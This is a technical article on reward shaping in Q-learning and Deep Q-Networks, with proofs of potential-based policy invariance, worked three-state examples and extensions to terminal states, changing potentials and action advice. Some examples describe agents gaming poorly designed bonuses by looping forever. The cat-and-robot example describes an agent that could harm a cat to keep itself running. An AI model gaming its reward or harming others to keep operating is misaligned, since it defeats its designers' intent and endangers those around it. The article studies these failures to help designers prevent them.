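# Reward shaping and auxiliary value terms in Deep Q-Networks: when they keep and when they change the optimal policy

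## Q-learning, Deep Q-Networks and where an extra term can enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximize its numerical reward. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) is an agent that uses a neural network to estimate the future reward from each available action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced the method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They trained the same network design on screen images from seven Atari video games, and it outperformed all earlier methods on six games and a human expert on three.

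Designers often give such an agent more than the task's reward, for example a bonus for approaching a goal, a penalty for breaking things, or an estimate of how well another agent is doing. Adding a reward during training is called reward shaping. An auxiliary value term is an estimate of future value for a second objective, combined with the agent's own estimates. Whether these additions change the optimal policy depends on their form and on where they enter the algorithm.

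### The decision problem and Q-learning

The standard model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action and not on earlier history. The task reward is R as the agent receives it before anyone adds to it. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the return is the discounted sum of rewards from some moment onward:

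r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its face value.

The Q-function of a policy, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The optimal Q-function, Q∗, assumes the best possible behaviour afterwards. An agent that knows Q∗ needs no further planning, since picking the action with the highest value in every state is an optimal policy. Q∗ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, in which E is the average over possible next states:

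Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′) ]

The right-hand side defines an operation that turns any table of Q-values into a new one. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, give a short proof that this operation is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two different tables shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its former size. The reward appears in both new tables and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This leaves γ times the difference between two maxima, and that difference cannot exceed the largest difference between the old tables. A contraction of this sort has exactly one fixed point, a table that the operation leaves unchanged, and that table is Q∗.

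Because the reward cancels, the argument works equally well for R + F, where F is any bounded extra reward that depends only on the state, the action and the next state. The fixed point still exists, but adding F can move it. By the same reasoning, if F never exceeds ε in absolute value, no optimal Q-value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 per step can shift a value by as much as 1. Such a shift can change the best action in a state only if the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

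An agent usually does not know P and cannot compute the average in the Bellman equation. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, uses samples instead. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent updates one entry of its table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here α is a step size, and the expression in square brackets is the target. Using the agent's current estimates inside the target is called bootstrapping.

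Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to Q∗ with probability 1 under four conditions. The table has a separate entry for every state-action pair, rewards are bounded, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The fourth condition is that the step sizes for each pair sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Roughly, the infinite sum lets an estimate move as far as necessary, and the finite sum of squares lets random noise die out.

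The theorem puts no other restriction on how the agent behaves while learning, so the agent can act at random and still learn the values of the best policy. This property, called off-policy learning, matters when a designer wants to influence the agent's actions without changing its values. DQN does not meet the condition about separate entries, and Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly without it.

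### The Deep Q-Network

No table could hold an entry for every possible Atari screen. DQN replaces the table with a neural network, Q(s, a; θ), whose adjustable weights are θ. The network of Mnih and colleagues took in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and had one output for each of the 4 to 18 actions in a game, so that a single pass gave the Q-values of all of them. Training repeats the following loop:

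1. The agent chooses an action. With probability ε it picks at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. This is ε-greedy choice. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and held it there.
2. It carries out the action, observes the reward r and the next state s′, and stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, a memory of recent experience.
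3. It draws a random batch of stored transitions, 32 in the original experiments. Consecutive frames look much alike, and random draws break up that correlation. They also let the agent learn from the same transition many times.
4. For each transition in the batch it computes a target, y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻). If the game ended at s′, the target is just r.
5. It adjusts θ a little in the direction that reduces the squared error:

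L(θ) = E[ (y − Q(s, a; θ))² ]

The weights θ⁻ belong to the target network, a copy of the main network that is fixed between periodic updates to the current weights. Without it, every adjustment to θ would also shift the targets that the network is trained to match. The 2013 algorithm had no target network, but later versions made it standard. Even with one, DQN lacks the convergence guarantee of tabular Q-learning, because an adjustment for one state also changes the values of others, and the values can diverge.

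### Four places for an extra term

The most familiar place is the reward. The designer adds F to each reward before the agent computes its target:

y = r + F(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

Bootstrapping then carries the effect of F back to earlier states, as it does for the task reward. A common example of F is a novelty bonus, β/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s and β sets the size of the bonus.

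The first DQN was trained on an altered reward. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that one learning rate would suit games with very different scores, and then tested the agent on the real games. In the notation above, they added F = sign(r) − r to the reward. They acknowledged that this could hurt performance, since the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. This F is an ad hoc term, meaning one with no proof that it preserves the optimal policy.

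A designer can also leave the reward alone and add a term B to the value of the next state inside the bootstrapped target:

y = r + γ maxₐ′ [ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) + B(s′, a′) ]

The term is now inside the maximum, so it can change which next action the target uses. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) uses B = C/(N + 1)ᴹ, with positive constants C and M, to keep the values of rarely tried actions high.

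Auxiliary value terms can also enter through the target. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) trains a second network on the weighted average w·y + (1 − w)·γ maxₐ′ Q(s̃′, a′; θ⁻), where y is the ordinary target and s̃′ is an imagined state in which the agent has swapped places with another agent nearby. The agent thus estimates the other agent's expected return as the return it would itself expect in that position. A higher w makes the agent more selfish, and w = 1 gives an ordinary DQN.

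Changing the loss is a third option. The target stays as it was, and the training procedure minimises the squared error plus something else:

L(θ) = E[ (y − Q(s, a; θ))² ] + λ G(θ)

In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), G encourages agreement with a human or other expert. It is zero when the expert's action has a Q-value at least a fixed margin above every alternative, and positive otherwise. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) describes the full loss as also including a squared error over several steps and a penalty on large network weights, each with its own coefficient. The errors based on the Bellman equation are still needed because G does not constrain how the values of consecutive states relate to each other. But if the expert's action is not the best one, or is truly better by less than the margin, no setting of the network weights can bring both G and the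 Bellman errors to zero.

Finally, the term can affect only the choice of action:

a = argmaxₐ [ Q(s, a; θ) + B(s, a) ]

Adding B only to action selection changes the agent's behaviour but not how it computes its targets. Because Q-learning is off-policy, its values in the tabular case still converge to Q∗ as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. But if B never fades, the agent keeps acting on Q + B, and the action that maximises this sum may not maximise Q.

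Rashid and colleagues give a small example of why it matters where an extra term is added. Suppose there is one state with two actions. Going left gives a reward of 0.1 and going right gives 1. All estimates start at zero, and the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate. If it goes left first, the left estimate rises above zero and the agent goes left forever. Adding a novelty bonus to the reward makes this worse, because only the action already taken receives it. Adding a bonus when choosing the action solves the problem. With C = 1 and M = 1, and with each try ending the episode, the left action scores at most 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 after one try, while the untried right action scores 0 + 1 = 1, so the agent goes right. Their full method adds terms to the reward, the target and the action choice, each with its own coefficient.

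Knox and Stone (2012) provide experimental evidence on the same point from outside DQN. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, they trained a model of a human's approval and disapproval and tested different ways of feeding its output into a learner. They used two simple control tasks, driving a car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. The two methods that influenced only action choice did best. Adding the same signal to the reward helped on the hill task but made no significant difference on the pole task, even at the best weight they tried. Their learner was SARSA(λ), which learns the values of the policy it is following, so these differences may not be the same size in DQN.

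*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) uses "reward shaping" only for terms added to the reward, and notes that the standard theorems apply directly only to those terms. A method that changes the action choice or the gradient needs a separate proof.

### What a proof of policy invariance settles

When someone describes an added term as safe, they could mean any of three things.

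Policy invariance means that the set of optimal policies is the same with and without the added term. It compares two decision problems, one with reward R and one with reward R + F, and does not involve a learning algorithm. The best-known terms with this property come from potential-based shaping, where F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and the potential function Φ assigns a number to each state. The next section gives the proof.

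The learner may still not reach that optimum. The agent that goes left forever fails even though its problem has an obvious best action and no added term. A term can also preserve the optimum but make it slower to find, for instance when Φ is high in a dead end. Bahrpeyma distinguishes whether a solution to the shaped problem also solves the original from whether the shaped problem is easier, and finds that theory offers much less on the second question. The gap between preserving the optimum and finding it is wider for DQN, because the network may not settle on the right values even without an added term.

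The last possible meaning is that the optimum is what the designer wanted. The task reward may capture this intended objective badly. Bussmann and colleagues describe a simulated robot that earns 1 point for every step it keeps operating, in a room with a cat that can disable it. The robot can also harm the cat, which then leaves, removing the only danger in the room. The task reward does not penalize this. Potential-based shaping would preserve every optimal policy for that reward, and if it worked well, the robot would learn to get rid of the cat sooner.

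A proof of policy invariance shows only that the added term leaves the optimal policy unchanged. How useful that is depends on why the designer added the term, and designers do so for two opposite reasons.

One reason to add an extra term is to help the agent find good behaviour sooner when the task reward is right but comes rarely or late. Knox and Stone treat human feedback this way, writing that it "provides guidance but not an objective". For this purpose, a change in the optimal policy is a fault, and the natural test is to train with the extra term and then measure performance on the task reward alone.

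The other reason to add a term is to correct a task reward that leaves something out. Bussmann and colleagues assume that the reward does not properly account for the preferences of other agents. If their added term left the set of optimal policies unchanged, it would fail wherever those policies do harm. An agent that avoids the harm may therefore score lower on the task reward, so the designer needs another measure to judge the result, such as the number of cats harmed.

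## Proof that potential-based shaping keeps the optimal policy

The central theorem about added rewards comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They asked which shaping rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their answer was the potential-based form

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Designers usually choose a potential Φ that rises towards the goal, such as the negative of the remaining distance, but the proof holds even if Φ is poorly chosen.

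The sufficiency half of the theorem is that if F has this form, R and R + F have the same optimal policies. The necessity half is that if F lacks this form, there are transition probabilities and a task reward R for which an optimal policy under R + F is not optimal under R.

The standard proof assumes that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. For tasks without discounting, Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, adds the condition that every policy eventually reaches an end state with no further rewards. In tasks that end, Φ should also be zero at the end states, as the next section explains.

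### Two proofs of sufficiency

One proof adds up the shaping rewards along a path. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. So does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps only two terms are left:

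γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task goes on forever, γᵀ shrinks to zero, and so does the first term. If the task ends in a state with zero potential, the first term is zero. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The argument also covers near-optimal policies. As Klassen points out, a policy that falls slightly short of the best return under R + F falls short by the same amount under R. This is useful in practice because a learner rarely finds the exact optimum. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, also use the sum to cover agents that see only part of their surroundings. The original theorem covers policies that choose actions from the full state, but the cancellation happens on every path, however the agent chose its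 actions.

The other proof works with Q-values. Start from the Bellman optimality equation for the task reward, subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average. Since Φ(s′) is the same for every next action a′, it can move inside the maximum:

Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ ( Q∗(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

Now call the left-hand side Q̂(s, a). The same expression appears inside the maximum, and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is F, so the equation becomes

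Q̂(s, a) = E[ r + F(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman optimality equation for R + F. It has only one solution, by the contraction argument in the previous section, so Q̂ must be the optimal Q-function of the shaped problem. Shaping therefore lowers every optimal Q-value in state s by Φ(s). Because this shift is the same for all actions in a state, it changes neither the best action nor the size of the action gap.

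The Q-value proof also implies that, under the conditions of Watkins and Dayan, a tabular Q-learner trained on R + F converges to Q∗ − Φ. Its Q-values differ from those of an unshaped learner, but the greedy actions are the same.

### A worked example with a loop

An example task has three states, A, B and the goal G, with γ = 0.9. From A, the agent can only move to B. From B, it can return to A or move to G, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. All other moves give zero reward.

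At B, exiting is worth 1. Returning to A, coming back and then exiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, because the reward arrives two steps later. The agent should exit, and the action gap is 0.19.

Suppose a designer wants to encourage progress and adds a bonus of 0.5 for each move from A to B. The agent can now collect the bonus repeatedly. Starting at B, an endless loop pays 0.5 after one step back to A, again two steps later, and so on:

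0.9 × 0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.45 / 0.19 ≈ 2.37

Looping is worth more than twice as much as reaching the goal, so the optimal policy for the shaped reward never reaches the goal. The optimal policy also never reaches the goal with any other bonus above 0.19/0.9, or about 0.211.

With a potential of 0.5 at B and 0 at A and G, the agent still gets a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for moving from A to B. But leaving B in either direction adds a shaping reward of −0.5. Exiting is now worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and returning to A is worth 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31, so the gap between them is still 0.19.

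| Added term | Value of exiting at B | Value of returning to A | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.81 | Exit |
| Bonus of 0.1 for A to B | 1 | 0.90 | Exit |
| Bonus of 0.5 for A to B | 1 | 2.37 | Return |
| Potential-based, Φ(B) = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | Exit |

A single move in a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, as the move from A to B does here. Bahrpeyma stresses this because people sometimes describe potential-based loops as giving no shaping reward. In general, a loop of L steps that starts and ends at s earns (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s). Here that is −0.095, a small loss. If Φ(B) were −0.5 instead, the loop would earn 0.095, but it would also delay the agent's shaping reward of 0.5 for exiting by two steps, which reduces that reward's value to 0.405 and exactly cancels the gain.

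Khabibullaev and Dandekar analyse the bonus max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), which rewards the agent when its potential rises but does not penalise it when the potential falls, so the bonuses do not cancel around a loop. Before discounting, going once around a loop earns half of the total up-and-down movement in Φ. Their example is a navigation task on a 9 by 9 grid with γ = 0.99, where Φ depends on the straight-line distance to the goal. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns, and repeating this forever is worth about 2.0, while reaching the goal gives a task reward of less than 1.

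The discount factor in the formula also matters. Parr (2024) mentions in the lecture slides *Shaping* that people sometimes leave it out and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the three-state task, leaving it out keeps the optimal policy when Φ(B) = 0.5 but changes it when Φ(B) = 3. Exiting is then worth 1 − 3 = −2. In each loop, the agent loses 3 on leaving B and gains 3 one step later, which is worth 2.7 after discounting. Looping forever is therefore worth −0.3/0.19, or about −1.58, so the agent prefers to loop. With the discount factor in the formula, exiting is still worth −2 but returning to A is worth −2.19, so the agent exits.

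### Why no other form is safe in every task

Proving necessity requires a task in which a given F changes the optimal policy. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, construct one with three states, modelled on the 1999 proof. The agent can go from s₁ to s₃ either directly or through s₂. Once it reaches s₃, nothing further happens and F is zero.

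First compare the shaping rewards on the two routes. The detour earns F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₃), and the direct route earns F(s₁, s₃). Call the difference Δ:

Δ = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₃) − F(s₁, s₃)

If Δ were zero for every s₁ and s₂, then setting Φ(s) = −F(s, s₃) would give F(s₁, s₂) = γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), so F would be potential-based. Therefore, if F is not potential-based, Δ is nonzero for at least one pair of states.

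Now let the task reward be Δ/2 for the direct route and 0 for everything else. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 under the task reward alone. The shaping rewards add Δ more to the detour than to the direct route, so the detour is better by Δ/2 once F is added. If Δ is negative, the same argument works with the routes swapped.

Suppose the agent, which gets the bonus of 0.5 for moving from A to B, could also go straight from A to G. Only the detour through B earns the bonus, so Δ = 0.5. If the direct route gives a task reward of 0.25 and the detour gives none, the agent should go direct, but with the bonus it takes the detour.

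It is even easier to construct a task where a bonus changes the optimal policy if the bonus depends on the action as well as the states. Two actions can lead to the same next state while one earns a bonus larger by δ. If the task reward favours the other action by δ/2, adding the bonus reverses the choice.

Each construction starts with a given F and then chooses a task in which F changes the optimal policy, so the theorem does not imply that every other F fails in every task. For example, a bonus of 0.1 for moving from A to B is not potential-based, yet the agent still exits in the original three-state task, where the gap shrinks from 0.19 to 0.10. The theorem means that no other form is safe for a designer who knows nothing about the transitions or the task reward. Bahrpeyma notes that readers sometimes take it to mean that all useful shaping must be potential-based, which is incorrect.

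The one standard exception is multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, which also preserves the optimal policy in every task, as Ng and colleagues acknowledge. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward is itself potential-based shaping, because setting Φ to −c/(1 − γ) in every state gives F = c.

Lu and colleagues proved the theorem for games with several agents, each with its own reward and potential. They showed that potential-based shaping preserves every Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own. Any other form of shaping can change the equilibria in some game.

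### Which reward changes preserve which quantities

When the transitions and the task reward are known, many more changes to the reward keep the optimal policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identified exactly which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They were studying how much can be inferred about a reward function from behaviour or preferences, which depends on how many different reward functions would produce the same data.

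Their condition for preserving the set of optimal policies uses a function Ψ that gives each state a number. A new reward R′ has the same optimal policies as R if and only if some Ψ satisfies

E[ R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a was optimal in s under R. Here Ψ plays the part of the optimal value function for the new reward. The condition thus requires the old best actions, and only those, to achieve the new best value.

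The bonus of 0.1 in the three-state task passes this test. With Ψ(B) = 1 and Ψ(A) = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, exiting achieves Ψ(B) exactly, and returning to A gives only 0.9. The bonus of 0.5 fails. Exiting still requires Ψ(B) = 1, so Ψ(A) = 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, and returning to A gives 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, which exceeds Ψ(B). The test's drawback as a design method is that it requires already knowing the optimal actions, which potential-based shaping does not.

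Preserving the optimal policies is also a weaker requirement than preserving other quantities that a learning system may use. Skalse and colleagues derived the following results for tasks with finitely many states and actions, where γ is between 0 and 1 and Φ is zero at end states. In the table, "redistribution" means changing the rewards for different possible next states while keeping each action's average reward the same. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, adding 1 to the reward for one and subtracting 1 from the reward for the other is a redistribution.

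| Quantity | Reward changes that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Q-values, for the optimal policy or any given policy | Redistribution only |
| Softmax policy based on Q∗ | Redistribution and potential-based shaping |
| Returns of all possible path fragments | Changes to impossible transitions only |
| Returns of all complete paths from a starting state | Shaping with Φ = 0 at every starting state, and changes to unreachable transitions |
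| Preferences between gambles over complete paths | Shaping with equal Φ at every starting state, positive scaling, and changes to unreachable transitions |
| Set of optimal policies | Every change that satisfies the condition on Ψ, including shaping, positive scaling and redistribution |

A softmax policy gives every action some chance of being chosen, with higher probabilities for actions with higher Q-values. These probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, which shaping doesn't change. Doubling the rewards doubles these differences, so the agent chooses the best action more often, even though the best action stays the same. Shaping also preserves the policies of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied.

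Shaping can change how path fragments rank, because fragments can start and end in any state. In the three-state task, moving from A to B and moving from B to A both have a task reward of zero. With Φ(B) = 0.5, their shaped returns are 0.45 and −0.5, so a person comparing them by shaped return would prefer the first, even though their task rewards are equal. Shaping does not change the ranking of complete paths from the same starting state.

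Shaping has an advantage over redistribution when the environment can change, for instance when a designer trains a robot in a simulator and then uses it in the real world. Redistribution keeps each action's average reward the same only for the original transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that if these probabilities change for every state and action, a redistributed reward can make any policy look optimal. A potential-based term still preserves the new task's optimal policy, because neither proof of sufficiency depends on the transition probabilities.

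### Shaping as a choice of starting values

The theorem does not describe how shaping affects a learner during training. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, in tabular Q-learning, a learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives only the task reward but starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value.

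The proof is by induction. Let the shaped learner's table be Q, and suppose that the other learner's table is Q + Φ, as it is at the start. Both now experience the same transition from s to s′ with task reward r. The shaped learner's error, meaning the difference between its target and its current estimate, is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The other learner gets no shaping reward, but its tables contain the potentials, so its error is

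r + γ maxₐ′ [ Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) ] − [ Q(s, a) + Φ(s) ]

Taking Φ(s′) out of the maximum turns this into the same expression. With the same step size, both learners therefore change the same entry by the same amount, and their tables still differ by exactly Φ after the update.

In the three-state task with Φ(B) = 0.5, suppose the shaped learner starts with all its values at zero. Its first move from A to B produces an error of 0.45, which is the shaping reward. The other learner starts with 0.5 for both actions at B, so its error on the same move is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If both learners then exit to G, the shaped learner's error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The other learner receives a reward of 1 but predicted 0.5, so its error is also 0.5.

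To behave identically, the two learners must also choose actions by a rule that depends only on differences between Q-values in a state. Greedy, ε-greedy and softmax selection all meet this condition. A rule such as "explore whenever every Q-value is below 0.2" does not, because adding Φ can move the values across the threshold. Wiewiora extends the result to SARSA and related temporal-difference methods, and concludes that when states are stored separately in a table, a designer could just as well set the initial Q-values instead of adding shaping rewards. He left continuous state spaces for future work, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks.

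The equivalence explains how a potential can help or hinder learning without changing the optimal policy. In Rashid and colleagues' example, the greedy agent keeps going left for a reward of 0.1 and never tries going right for 1. Shaping with Φ = 1 in the only state and 0 at the end is equivalent to starting with high value estimates. Going left then earns 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so its estimate falls below zero and the agent tries going right. With Φ = −1, which is equivalent to starting with low estimates, going left earns 1.1 and the agent still never tries going right.

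Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks where the agent has to find a goal, initial values below the true ones can make the time to first reach it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In environments without randomness, initial values above the true ones keep that growth polynomial. With high initial values, every action that brings the agent no closer to the goal turns out worse than expected, which pushes the agent towards actions it has not tried.

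### The ideal potential and the 1999 experiments

If shaping amounts to choosing starting values, the natural choice is each state's true value, given by the optimal value function V∗(s), which is the highest Q∗(s, a) over all actions a. With Φ = V∗, every state's optimal value in the shaped problem is zero.

It also removes the need to look ahead. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, show that the average reward for a single step becomes

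E[ r + γV∗(s′) − V∗(s) ] = Q∗(s, a) − maxₐ′ Q∗(s, a′)

This is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. An agent can then identify optimal actions from their average immediate reward alone. In the three-state task, V∗ is 0.9 at A, 1 at B and 0 at G. Moving from A to B now earns 0, exiting earns 1 − 1 = 0, and returning to A earns 0.81 − 1 = −0.19, a penalty equal to the action gap at B.

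Zou and colleagues call this choice optimal for credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions led to a later reward. Their proof establishes the sign of each average reward but does not bound how many samples a learner needs. The agent must still try the actions, and where outcomes are random it must try them several times to estimate the averages. Parr notes that with this choice and a complete model of the environment, value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman operation to all states, finishes in a single pass.

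Knowing V∗ means having already solved the task, so in practice designers look for a rough approximation. Ng and colleagues tested this idea on square grids with the start and the goal in opposite corners. As Klassen describes the set-up, the agent could try to move in any of four directions. The move succeeded with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent went in a random direction. Each step gave a reward of −1 without discounting, so the best policy was to reach the goal as fast as possible.

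From most cells, an attempt to move towards the goal makes about 0.8 steps of progress on average, because the random moves roughly cancel out. That suggests the estimate

Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance to the goal) / 0.8

where Manhattan distance is the number of horizontal and vertical steps. On a 10 by 10 grid, for example, the start is 18 steps from the goal and Φ₀ is −22.5 there. With this potential, trying to move towards the goal earns −1 + 0.8/0.8 = 0 on average in most cells, and trying to move away earns −2. This is close to the ideal pattern in which only optimal actions have an average reward of zero.

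Ng and colleagues also tried 0.5Φ₀, which halves every estimated value. The average rewards are then about −0.5 for moving towards the goal and −1.5 for moving away. Without shaping, both are −1, and the agent learns nothing about direction until it has reached the goal and the effect has spread back through its value estimates.

In another experiment, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state recorded which flags it had already collected. The potential was

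Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) · t

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed. The potential thus starts at −0.9t and rises by 0.2t with each flag, to −0.1t after the fourth. This treats the task as five equal stages and places the agent halfway through the current one. It ignores where the agent actually stands between flags, and Ng and colleagues compared it with a more finely tuned estimate, Φ₁.

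They report "substantial reductions in learning time" from potentials based on distance and on subgoals. But the plain grids were a favourable test because, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out, they contained no walls, so the Manhattan distance was also the length of the shortest path. In a maze, the same potential can reward an agent for walking up to a wall when the way to the goal leads around it.

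## Proofs and counterexamples for terminal states, changing potentials, advice and exploration bonuses

Ng and colleagues proved their theorem for a fixed potential that depends only on the state, in tasks that never end or that always end in the same state. Many designers need results that also cover tasks that can end in several states, potentials that change as the agent learns, advice about actions, or bonuses that depend on everything the agent has seen.

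Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, give a test that covers all of these cases. Suppose the agent is at step t of an episode that ends at step N, and let Φₜ be the potential at step t, whatever it depends on. From step t onward, the discounted shaping rewards cancel as before and leave

γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ

If the expected value of this remainder does not depend on the agent's action at step t, the optimal policies stay the same. Each extension can make the expected value of one or both of these terms depend on that action.

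### Terminal states

The first term vanishes in an endless task, but in a task that ends, it depends on where the agent stops, which its actions help to decide. Grześ concluded in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that the potential must be zero at the end of every episode.

For example, suppose the three-state task, still with Φ(B) = 0.5, also has a trap T that the agent can enter from B. The trap ends the task and gives no reward. If the designer mistakenly sets Φ(T) = 2, entering the trap gives a shaped reward of 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.3, while exiting to the goal still gives 0.5, so the optimal policy for the shaped reward ends in the trap. With Φ(T) = 0, entering the trap gives −0.5 and the agent goes to the goal.

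Giving every end state the same nonzero potential can also change the optimal policy, because discounting makes the remaining shaping term depend on when the episode ends. If Φ is −2 at both T and G, exiting to the goal is worth 1 − 1.8 − 0.5 = −1.3. Moving between A and B forever is worth −0.5, so the agent never ends the episode.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the rule using the link between shaping and starting Q-values. An end state's Q-values must be zero because nothing follows it. A nonzero potential there is equivalent to starting with the wrong Q-values, and the agent never corrects them because it takes no action from an end state.

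Designers also cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps, H, often in non-terminal states. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the resulting bias as γᴴΦ(s_H). With γ = 0.99, about 60 percent of the final potential stays in the return when the limit is 50 steps, and less than 1 percent when it is 500. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero at the last step of every episode, whatever state the agent is in.

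*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) illustrates a drawback of always setting the final potential to zero, using a task that gives a reward only at the goal. All episodes that start in the same state and miss the goal then have the same shaped return, so an agent that stops one step short gets the same total as one that never moved. The paper's method therefore keeps nonzero final potentials to speed up learning, although this may change the optimal policy.

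### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to update the potential during training, for instance as the agent's own value estimates improve. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012), Devlin and Kudenko proved that this preserves the optimal policy if the shaping reward has the form

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

Here Φₜ is the potential in use when the agent leaves s, and Φₜ₊₁ is the one in use when it arrives in s′. The agent then leaves s′ under the same potential, so Φₜ₊₁(s′) appears again with the opposite sign and cancels. The sum from step t onward is −Φₜ(s), which is the same for every action. The earlier conditions on bounds and final potentials still apply.

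Using the same version of the potential for both states breaks the cancellation. Suppose that in the three-state task Φ(B) is 0.5 at even steps and 0 at odd steps, and that the agent starts in A at step 0. It can then be in A only at even steps and in B only at odd steps. If F is γΦₜ(s′) − Φₜ(s), each move from A to B earns 0.45, but leaving B subtracts nothing because Φ(B) has dropped to 0. This is the same as an ordinary bonus of 0.45, which is above the 0.211 at which looping becomes better than reaching the goal. With the correct pairing, Φ(B) is already 0 when the agent arrives in B, so the move earns no bonus.

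As Forbes and colleagues report, Devlin and Kudenko also proved that changing potentials preserve Nash equilibria with several agents. But shaping with a changing potential is no longer equivalent to choosing the starting Q-values, because a single set of starting values cannot reproduce guidance that changes later.

The proof does not restrict how the designer chooses each new potential. But Bahrpeyma cautions that the guarantee applies to a decision problem whose state includes everything the potential depends on. If Φ depends only on the training step, adding a clock to the state is enough. If it depends on the agent's network weights or stored experience, the state must include those too. A result about this enlarged problem does not imply that the original task keeps its optimal policy. A replay buffer can also break the pairing by combining an old departure value with a new arrival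 value.

### Advice about actions

A potential over states cannot directly express advice such as "turn left here". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan addressed this in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003) by letting the potential depend on the action:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a′ is the agent's next action. The sum now leaves −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the learned values are Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s, a). To recover the optimal policy, the agent must add the potential back when it chooses an action:

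a = argmaxₐ [ Q̂(s, a) + Φ(s, a) ]

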